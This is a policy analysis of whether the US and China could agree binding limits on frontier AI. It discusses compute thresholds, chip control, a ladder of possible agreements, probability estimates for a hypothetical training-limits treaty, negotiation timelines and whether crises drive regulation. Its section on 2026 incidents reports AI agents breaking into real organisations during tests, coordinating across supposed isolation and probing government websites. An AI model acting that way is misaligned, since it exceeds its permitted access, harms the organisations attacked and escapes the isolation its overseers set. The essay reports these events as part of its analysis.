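# Global coordination to regulate frontier AI: its prospects and its probability

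## What counts as effective coordination

Global coordination on frontier AI would mean an arrangement between states that limits how companies develop the most advanced AI systems. The United States and China matter most because nearly all the companies at or near the frontier are based in one or the other. As of December 2026, no such arrangement exists. Governments have signed declarations, opened channels of communication and passed national laws, but people looking at this record disagree sharply about whether binding limits could follow. Some of the disagreement is political, but much of it arises because "an AI agreement" can mean anything from a hotline between governments to a worldwide halt on development.

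The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier AI is the most capable of these at a given time, together with the work of building their successors, so the models it covers change from year to year. Most calls for rules stem from worries about frontier AI. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre, lists four that recur across governments: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control.

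Regulators usually decide which models a rule covers by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A company can estimate this before training starts, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. The rule applies to models above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. Several jurisdictions have adopted or proposed thresholds near 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. According to GCSP, South Korea's rules and those of TC260, a Chinese standards committee, both use roughly that figure, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the same threshold for the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives.

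But compute is a crude proxy for danger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how OLMo 3.1 Think 32B comes close to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), largely because its makers cleaned and selected their data well. Bengio and colleagues add that some recent gains come from letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which training compute doesn't measure. So a compute threshold in an international agreement would need regular revision, and the parties would have to agree on who revises it.

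### Who builds frontier AI, and who controls the chips

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the research group Epoch AI's capability index has come from the United States. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists the Chinese developers as the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put it at possibly up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

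Other figures make the race look much closer. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's index, reported a performance gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. These figures need not contradict Epoch AI's estimate. A percentage compares scores on one day, while a lag in months compares the dates on which each side reached the same level. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a difference of a few points can represent months of work. Months are the more useful unit for working out what happens if one side slows down.

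AI hardware is far more unevenly distributed than AI models. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the worldwide shortage of AI chips gives the United States extra leverage,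 since every chip has several buyers waiting.

That control is incomplete. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the compute there. The US government also licenses some sales. Still, rules that bound about a dozen developers and a few chip firms would cover nearly all frontier AI. That is an unusually small number of parties for a global problem, but coordinating them is difficult because the developers answer to two rival governments, the US and China, and the factory that supplies almost all of them is in Taiwan, which China claims.

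### Whether national rules would be enough

One objection to letting each country regulate its own companies is that AI work would move to countries with lighter rules. McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that such countries could attract AI investment much as offshore financial centres attracted capital. This objection seems weaker for frontier training than for most industries. A company can change its legal address in a week, but it can't move its data centres, and the United States hosts more than ten times as many of those as any other country. This barrier to relocation would eventually weaken, but slowly, because building data centres abroad takes years and requires chips whose supply Washington can restrict.

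The more serious worry is that a rival overtakes. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a similar view, though he favours a slowdown. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, and that if they slow by more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

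ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers the best-developed reply, which is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is around half of that. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk uses, attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

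ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce, and the whole calculation assumes that Chinese labs don't make up the shortfall by using their chips more efficiently. The reply also works best for the mildest rule, holding back releases, which doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the labs. By ChinaTalk's account, rules that did slow it, such as caps on compute or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would take away a sizable part of the US lead, though probably not all of it.

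Domestic rules can bind the leading developers up to a point, but stricter limits depend more on China's participation. A testing requirement that delays developers by three months would leave part of a seven-month lead intact, while a halt of several years would exceed all of these figures. The politically acceptable delay may be even shorter than the lead allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Congress may still try domestic rules. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks at frontier developers, though divided government left their scope and timing uncertain.

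### Four tests

Effective coordination is an arrangement that covers the states where companies build frontier AI, limits what developers would otherwise do, is obeyed, and takes effect in time. A treaty could meet all four conditions, but so could a pair of matching national laws. For each condition, recent diplomacy includes an effort that failed to meet it.

Effective coordination must cover at least the United States and China. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) China did not sign, so the declaration can't restrain Chinese developers, even if it protects supply chains. China's foreign ministry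 objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

It is harder to judge whether an agreement sets real limits, because its effect has to be compared with what companies would have done anyway. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), concludes that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain the development of frontier capabilities. An American executive order of June 2026 is typical. According to GCSP, it sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, with no licence required. This test also conflicts with the previous one, because the easiest way to get every important state to sign is to require nothing difficult of any of them.

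Compliance means that the parties obey even when cheating would benefit them. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Both governments may well mean to honour the agreement, but neither has a text to hold the other to.

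An agreement is timely if it takes effect before the point of no return, after which it could no longer prevent the outcome its signatories feared. Nobody knows when that point is, but the pace of diplomacy is easier to observe. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for AI incidents in September, and VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet working. Two months is not a long delay by diplomatic standards, but this mechanism was only a means of notifying each other. Chinese models take about seven months to match American ones. If negotiators needed two years to agree on limits to training, both countries would by then have systems well beyond those they had when the talks began.

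### From a hotline to a moratorium

The arrangements that governments and campaigners have proposed can be put in order of how much they demand.

1. An incident hotline lets officials warn each other when something goes wrong: in September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* recounts.
2. Shared testing standards have both countries look for the same dangers in comparable ways: Bessent said before the November summit that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.
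3. Binding duties on developers put legal obligations on companies: California's SB 53 already makes developers report critical safety incidents, and an international version would have both Washington and Beijing impose such duties.
4. Verified limits on training cap what developers may build and let each side check that the other complies: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has drafted an agreement that combines caps on training compute with monitoring of chips.
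5. A moratorium halts training or deployment above a stated limit: Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and a moratorium between states would need Beijing to do the same.

Each side must give up more and reveal more at each higher rung. A hotline needs only a few officials and an agreed definition of an incident, and it is especially useful to rivals who distrust each other. Under binding duties, each government polices its own companies, so it can keep their secrets within the country. Verified limits would require some disclosure to outsiders. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. A moratorium would require both powers to stop competing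 for what they most want to win.

Only the upper part of this ladder can amount to effective coordination. Even a hotline that worked perfectly could leave every developer free to train whatever it likes. Binding duties are a borderline case because their effect depends on their content. A duty to report an accident limits developers very little, while a duty to pass a safety test before release can stop a product.

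GCSP thinks limited coordination makes stronger coordination more likely, because in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance states began with narrow, practical measures and built outward. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles will lead to stronger coordination, and expect rapid progress only once a crisis makes the consequences of inaction too serious. On either view, signing a limited commitment requires little of a state, so it is weak evidence that the state will accept a more demanding one.

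Whether the United States and China will sign anything on AI is a different question from whether they will verifiably limit the training of frontier models. They have more or less done the first already. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported their September deal to hold regular talks, and the same summit produced the incident channel. On the second, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, said that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", while explaining why Trump felt free to go ahead with the talks. Verified limits require an agreement and much more, so they must be less likely than an agreement alone. Someone can therefore be nearly certain that the two countries will sign something and still give verified limits almost no chance.

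Some members of both parties in the US Congress want mandatory rules for frontier developers, and GCSP reports that Chinese frameworks already call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. The United States and China could therefore adopt matching requirements without either government conceding much to the other. Whether those requirements would count as effective coordination depends on whether they could ever stop a company from training or releasing a model.

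## Breaking the probability into steps

Before the United States and China could limit training, their governments would have to become worried enough to consider it, start negotiating, and finish while limits could still help. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives the probability that all of them happen. Oliver Guest estimated the steps in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, written soon after the release of GPT-4. He did not do the final multiplication, but he set out the conditions behind each number, so a reader can finish the calculation and see which inputs matter most.

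Guest studied one hypothetical agreement, called CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). Its members would ban training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Regulators would identify these runs by proxies such as size. Members would check on each other through on-site inspections and monitoring built into chips, and would cooperate to keep AI chips out of countries that hadn't joined. CHARTS is a case of verified limits on training, so Guest's estimates don't apply to a hotline or shared testing standards, which would be much easier to agree on.

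### The risk awareness moment

CHARTS would stop companies from doing training runs they expect to profit from, and it would let inspectors into their data centres. Guest doubted that governments would accept this without a large change in how people saw AI. He called that change a risk awareness moment, the point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high among the relevant people that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. A measure is extreme if it was politically unthinkable beforehand or is very burdensome, by which Guest mostly meant that it costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

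Many people who write about AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a frightening accident that changes minds. Guest's blog post *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* explains that he wanted a broader concept because concern can build up gradually, and might be caused by a book or a speech rather than an accident. Who needs to be convinced also depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies might require only their leaders to be convinced, while a treaty requires officials and perhaps voters.

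Guest thought it 90% likely that CHARTS would require a risk awareness moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and 60% likely that it would require one among the general public in at least one of them. Neither figure estimates how likely such a moment is. One alarmed country might be enough, because it could offer side-payments (concessions on other issues) to the other country in return for joining. Still, if American policy elites had a risk awareness moment, Guest gave a 70% chance that their Chinese counterparts would have one within a year, since both groups would see the same accidents and could influence each other.

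Alarm alone wouldn't produce an agreement. Leaders could understand the danger and still decide that the benefits of advanced AI justified it, or each government could fear that the other would cheat. Some audiences may never become alarmed, for example if AI advances too quickly for public opinion to catch up. The AI security incidents of 2026 may have brought officials closer, but neither government has accepted limits as demanding as those in CHARTS.

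### From alarm to serious negotiation

Guest estimated a 40% chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously for CHARTS. That figure depends on two conditions and a demanding definition:

- Risk awareness moments have happened among policy elites and among the general public, in both countries.
- Advocates are pushing hard. At least ten full-time people from the "longtermist" part of AI governance (people who give great weight to humanity's distant future) work mainly on getting this agreement. They also accept a loss of credibility like the one that followed Slaughterbots, a campaign against autonomous weapons that some US officials found sensationalist.
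- "Serious" negotiation means that all parties act in good faith and want an agreement so badly that they would eventually sign one, unless an existential catastrophe or the point of no return came first.

Guest expected the talks to happen in two stages, because he thought China wouldn't want an agreement that left out American allies capable of building advanced AI, such as the United Kingdom. The United States and some allies would first agree informally on what they wanted from China. He thought this was 60% likely, given the two conditions. If they did agree, he thought there was a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would begin. Multiplying the two gives 42%, which he rounded to 40%.

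He chose the lower number because leaders might still distrust China, dislike intrusive inspections and want to keep their freedom to act alone, even after a risk awareness moment, when they would widely accept that the danger was high and that CHARTS could reduce it. The 70% is higher because Washington would by then have accepted a deal in principle. Bargaining could still fail, for example over a refusal to accept adequate verification.

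Both numbers are Guest's own judgement, because he searched hard for a dataset showing how often countries make the agreements they propose and found none. The 70% looks like the less reliable of the two. He defines talks that would collapse over verification as not serious, so the figure has to account for every dispute about inspections, including those that surface late. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes, which is a reason to lower it. If it were 40%, the combined figure would be 24%.

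### How long negotiations take

Guest estimated the time between alarm and signature using five reference classes, or sets of comparable past agreements, and gave each a weight. The last column below is each class's weight multiplied by its mean.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow, such as SALT I and New START | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
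| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons (SALT I, the INF Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements for richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.54 |

The total gives Guest's starting point of about 4.5 years. For the two multilateral classes, he used data from Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011), which covers the negotiation of 168 agreements.

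The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but supply two-fifths of the total, and without them the average falls to 3.3 years. These agreements let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect states that have renounced nuclear weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Guest measured from the date a country joined the treaty to the date its safeguards agreement came into force, so the 9.4 years may include long periods when nobody was in a hurry. Dropping the class would probably still be a mistake, because it is the only one made up entirely of inspection agreements, and inspection may well be the hardest part of an AI deal.

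The averages for all five classes also leave out unfinished negotiations. Rose and Moser's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* discusses the Doha round of world trade talks, which by then had run for more than a decade with no end in sight. Guest's definition of serious negotiation partly deals with this by excluding talks that would never succeed, but it doesn't exclude talks that would succeed after 15 years.

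Guest lowered the estimate from 4.5 years to a best guess of four, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because he expected leaders who feared a catastrophe to work faster than the negotiators of most past treaties. He also thought that AI tools might help find compromises and that advocates could do some of the preparation in advance. But AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and countries seem to make fewer agreements now than during the Cold War. The four years start at the risk awareness moment rather than at the first meeting, which adds some months.

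Fear of catastrophe produces a reduction of only half a year. Guest's explanation is that even frightened governments might stall to keep their options open until they knew which safety measures worked best.

### Finishing the calculation

Guest didn't estimate how likely a risk awareness moment is, or how much time would separate it from the point of no return. Any values for these are assumptions, so the calculation below is only an illustration. It uses this formula:

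P(signed in time) = P(alarm) × 0.40 × P(T < W)

Here P(alarm) is the chance that Guest's condition about risk awareness moments is met, T is the time from that moment to a signature, and W is the window from that moment to the point of no return. Guest pictured T as roughly lognormal, which makes taking less than half the median time as likely as taking more than double. An interval of two to eight years implies a median of √(2 × 8) = 4 years and a standard deviation of ln 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.42, for the natural logarithm of T. The chance of signing within W years is then Φ(ln(W/4) ÷ 0.42), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For a three-year window, ln(0.75) ÷ 0.42 is about −0.68, which gives 25%.

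| Window (years) | Chance of signing within it | After the 40% | If alarm is 50% likely | If alarm is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% | 17% | 30% |

The 50% column is less pessimistic than it may look because Guest's condition covers elites and publics in both countries. If American policy elites have a 70% chance of a risk awareness moment, and China has Guest's 70% chance of following within a year, the combined probability is 49% before accounting for either public.

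Once signed, an agreement still has to take effect. Guest gave a 70% chance that, within six months of signing, the parties would either have CHARTS fully in force or be mostly following it informally. To allow for those six months in a three-year window, they would have to sign within two and a half years, and the chance of that is about 13%. Multiplying by 70% gives 9% instead of 25%, plus a little for deals that countries sign early and implement slowly. Guest's 70% estimate depends on frightened governments moving fast. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to come into force, from its signing in January 1993 to April 1997.

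### How much time there might be

AI forecasts discussed during 2026 imply very different windows. If we generously assume that the alarm condition is fully met at the start of 2027, only the 40% and the time factor remain.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If that were the point of no return and it came at the end of 2027, governments would have 12 months, and their chance of signing in time would be below 0.1%. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected slightly slower progress in a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), when his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end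 of 2028. Two years would give governments a 5% chance of signing, or 2% after multiplying by the 40%.

Longer forecasts give a much higher probability, even with identical politics. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, described a model from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, with typical dates of May 2031 for AI that can develop software almost autonomously and July 2034 for superintelligence. The chance of a signed agreement would be 23% if the window ended on the first date and 37% if it ended on the second. For someone who expects the point of no return in the 2040s, time is hardly a constraint and the figure approaches Guest's 40%.

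None of these milestones is itself a point of no return. A government could probably still shut down a data centre full of automated researchers, at least at first. But better methods might let developers build dangerous systems with training runs too small for CHARTS to catch, which would make the agreement useless earlier.

The forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project became known for a scenario set in 2027, then pushed its model's dates back by about four years in December 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again, and the November forecast returned to 2027. That last change followed an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was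 making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. Because the forecast shifted this much on one uncertain estimate, it could shift back.

There are also reasons not to rely on the longer dates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most, and AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. By 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) was reporting that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

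Guest gave another reason to expect a short window. Plausible causes of a risk awareness moment include a serious AI accident and systems that look very powerful. By the time either alarms governments, AI may be close to being able to cause an existential catastrophe. The top rows of the table are therefore more realistic than the bottom one, unless something other than AI's capabilities causes the alarm.

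### Problems with multiplying steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage and a 2% chance of passing all six, but Trump won the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this case to warn that anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. It quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the approach "a doomed methodology".

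The arithmetic is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint, which is that people forget to make this assumption. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. The remaining two, at 50% each, implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

Guest made his 70% conditional on the previous step, but he may not have adjusted it far enough. American and allied leaders would have to be very frightened to agree to restrain their own companies, and leaders that frightened might be more than 70% likely to start serious talks with China. They might also finish those talks sooner than Guest expected. People's estimates also tend towards the middle of the scale, and multiplying several middling estimates gives a small number whatever the true probability is.

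This matters much less when time is short. Raising Guest's 60% to 80% and his 70% to 90% increases the combined figure from 42% to 72%. With a four-year window and a 50% chance of alarm, the same changes increase the result from 10% to 18%. With a two-year window, it stays below 2%.

Correlation can also make the product too high. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI advances fast, so alarm is 90% likely but the window is only two years. In the other, AI advances slowly, so alarm is 30% likely and the window is six years. Working through each future separately gives about 2% and 10%, an average of 6%. Combining the average chance of alarm (60%) with the average window (four years) instead gives 12%, twice as much. Fast progress probably does make alarm more likely and the window shorter, so this correlation probably inflates the result in the table above.

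Another weakness is that a chain of steps covers only one route to the outcome. Guest's 40% is for the two-stage route, which he thought had a 50% chance of being the most tractable format. He gave direct talks between Washington and Beijing a 30% chance, and had little hope for a treaty led by other countries because they couldn't compel either power to join. If the allies failed to agree among themselves, an American president might still go to China alone. A 25% chance of that would add ten percentage points to the 40%. Trump and Xi have dealt with each other directly in 2026, which makes this route look more plausible than it did in 2023.

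But the chain also leaves out steps that would lower the probability. It ends when the agreement is signed, or at most six months later, and effective coordination requires both sides to keep complying when they could gain by cheating.

### Ways to negotiate faster

When the window is short, faster talks would help far more than greater political will. If the median time to a signature fell from four years to two, with a 90% interval of one to four years, the chance of signing within two years would rise from 5% to 50%. Multiplied by the 40% from the earlier step, the combined probability would be 20% instead of 2%.

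Making the agreement temporary may save time. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) took a random sample of agreements on different issues and found that those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Some of the difference may be because countries choose temporary terms for easier subjects. Guest's nuclear cases also include temporary deals, such as New START, so simply halving his four years would be wrong. Still, a government risks less by signing a two-year cap than a permanent one, so it has less reason to fight over every clause.

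Having fewer parties should help too. Rose and Moser found that talks on 88 regional trade agreements lasted longer when more countries took part. This favours direct talks between the United States and China, unless China insists on binding American allies. Guest's two-stage format is a compromise in which the allies first settle their position informally, then act almost as a single party.

The agreement with China could be informal as well. Guest thought if CHARTS came about, there was at least a 40% chance it would start as something less formal than a treaty, such as an executive agreement. An American president can make one without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. This would save time, mostly after the signature, but a later president could abandon the deal more easily.

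Advocates can also draft an agreement before governments want one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has its own draft. An existing draft saves negotiators some work on definitions and structure, but it can't settle whether Beijing will admit inspectors. Guest expected this kind of preparation to help only a little. He was more enthusiastic about developing and testing compute monitoring in advance, because he thought complex verification was the most likely cause of a long delay between signing an agreement and carrying it out.

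Kokotajlo doubts that a deal would look like one big treaty. In his interview, he compared it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were in constant contact about who would do what, even though the two countries had previously been close to enemies and Soviet spies were targeting the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side working together in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because Washington and Moscow were already fighting the same enemy, but it suggests that cooperation could begin before the text of a deal is finished. Guest likewise thought that governments might apply some measures during the talks to show good faith.

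Early restraint could also lengthen the window. If both countries paused their largest training runs for a year while negotiators worked, a three-year window might become four years, and the chance of signing in time would double from 25% to 50%. But they would first have to agree on the pause, and each would want a way to check that the other had stopped.

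## What would make governments willing to accept limits

Guest's calculation starts with the chance of alarm, which he did not estimate. The events of 2026 give some evidence. AI agents broke into real organisations, the heads of several leading companies asked for a slowdown, and American voters gave control of Congress to a party that promises to regulate AI. By early December, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding limit on frontier AI.

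### The case that only a crisis will do it

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. Experts often understand a danger for years while governments do nothing, because acting is expensive and powerful interests can block it. A visible disaster changes this for a while. Leaders see the harm inaction causes, authority passes to a few officials, and the usual opponents can no longer block action. The opportunity ends when attention shifts or another crisis arrives.

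Wilkinson and colleagues' best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets. Governments made the G20 the main forum for economic coordination and set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. They also agreed on Basel III, a set of standards that makes banks hold more capital. Banks dislike this because it lowers their returns, so the standards were a real limit on a powerful industry. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the result to several conditions holding at once: every major economy was hit, regulators understood how the failures spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act.

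Chernobyl is a weaker example for anyone who wants limits on AI. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two binding conventions that Cold War tension had previously held up. One required countries to notify each other of accidents and the other dealt with emergency help, but neither restricted which reactors a country could build. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994. If AI diplomacy took the same course, a disaster would quickly produce agreements on notification and emergency help, but anything like CHARTS would take much longer.

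### Crises that produced little, or the wrong thing

COVID-19 had the scale and urgency that the argument requires. The official death count is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. Yet governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other, and important commitments in the eventual Pandemic Agreement are non-binding. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and a weak World Health Organization.

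In May 2017, the WannaCry malware infected over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost around $8 billion. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to take charge. Alarm about social media after the 2016 US election did not lead to reform even in the US. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) recounts the journalist Casey Newton's warning that Congress never passed meaningful regulation and left most of the regulating to judges and juries.

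Wilkinson and colleagues use their cases to describe the kind of crisis most likely to produce lasting rules. In such a crisis, the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers about equally, people already trust the technical experts in that field, and institutions for coordination already exist. This profile is plausible, but it hasn't been independently tested, because they chose the cases by hand and derived the profile from them. The cases do at least show that a global catastrophe is not enough to produce lasting rules.

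Alarm can also produce the wrong policy. After the attacks of September 2001, governments improved financial monitoring and security cooperation, but the United States also invaded Iraq, which had played no part in them. With AI, the obvious danger is that fear of the technology becomes fear of a rival country. Something like this happened in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes members of both parties pushing for stricter chip export controls in the annual defence bill soon after a report that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive to be a Chinese asset. Export controls may be good policy, but they make it harder for Beijing to believe that an American proposal for mutual limits is sincere.

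Governments have agreed to some limits without a disaster to prompt them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases on the continent and let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's stations, when neither had much to gain there. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase down a family of refrigerant gases, and could move fairly quickly because an American-led draft had been ready for years. The European Union passed its AI Act without an AI catastrophe, although France and Germany first weakened the rules for the models that other AI products are built on.

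In each of these cases, the parties either gave up little or had few companies at the frontier of the industry they were regulating. Limits on training would require the United States and China to hold back an industry that both consider decisive. The argument that governments will accept limits only after a crisis is probably right for that kind of agreement, though a crisis might be needed only to get one of the two governments to make an offer.

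### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI said its agents had also probed US government websites, and it paused training of its latest models.

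These events partly fit the profile. The companies admitted what had happened, outsiders investigated, and cybersecurity has respected experts. But the events harmed only a handful of organisations, and American systems caused the damage, so China had no comparable loss. No international body had the authority to respond.

In November, Bessent also placed blame where it was convenient, telling CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic contradict him. If officials can blame AI attacks on a rival after American companies have publicly admitted to several, a larger incident with an unclear cause could easily lead to a dispute over blame, as COVID-19 did.

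### The companies ask for a slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also counts Google's leadership among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

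Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced. He implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since sounded closer to Amodei. In a 22 November essay, which VOA reported, Wang found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, and called on researchers to leave the "default path".

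Industries rarely ask for this, and the request removes one of the barriers that Wilkinson and colleagues described in March, when they expected companies to resist costly rules. But the promises so far would restrict companies much less than a cap on training. An evaluator working inside a company can report a problem but may have no power to stop a training run. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Amodei's second and third steps depend on rivals and governments, so a company can support them without having to do anything yet.

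### What Trump has ruled out

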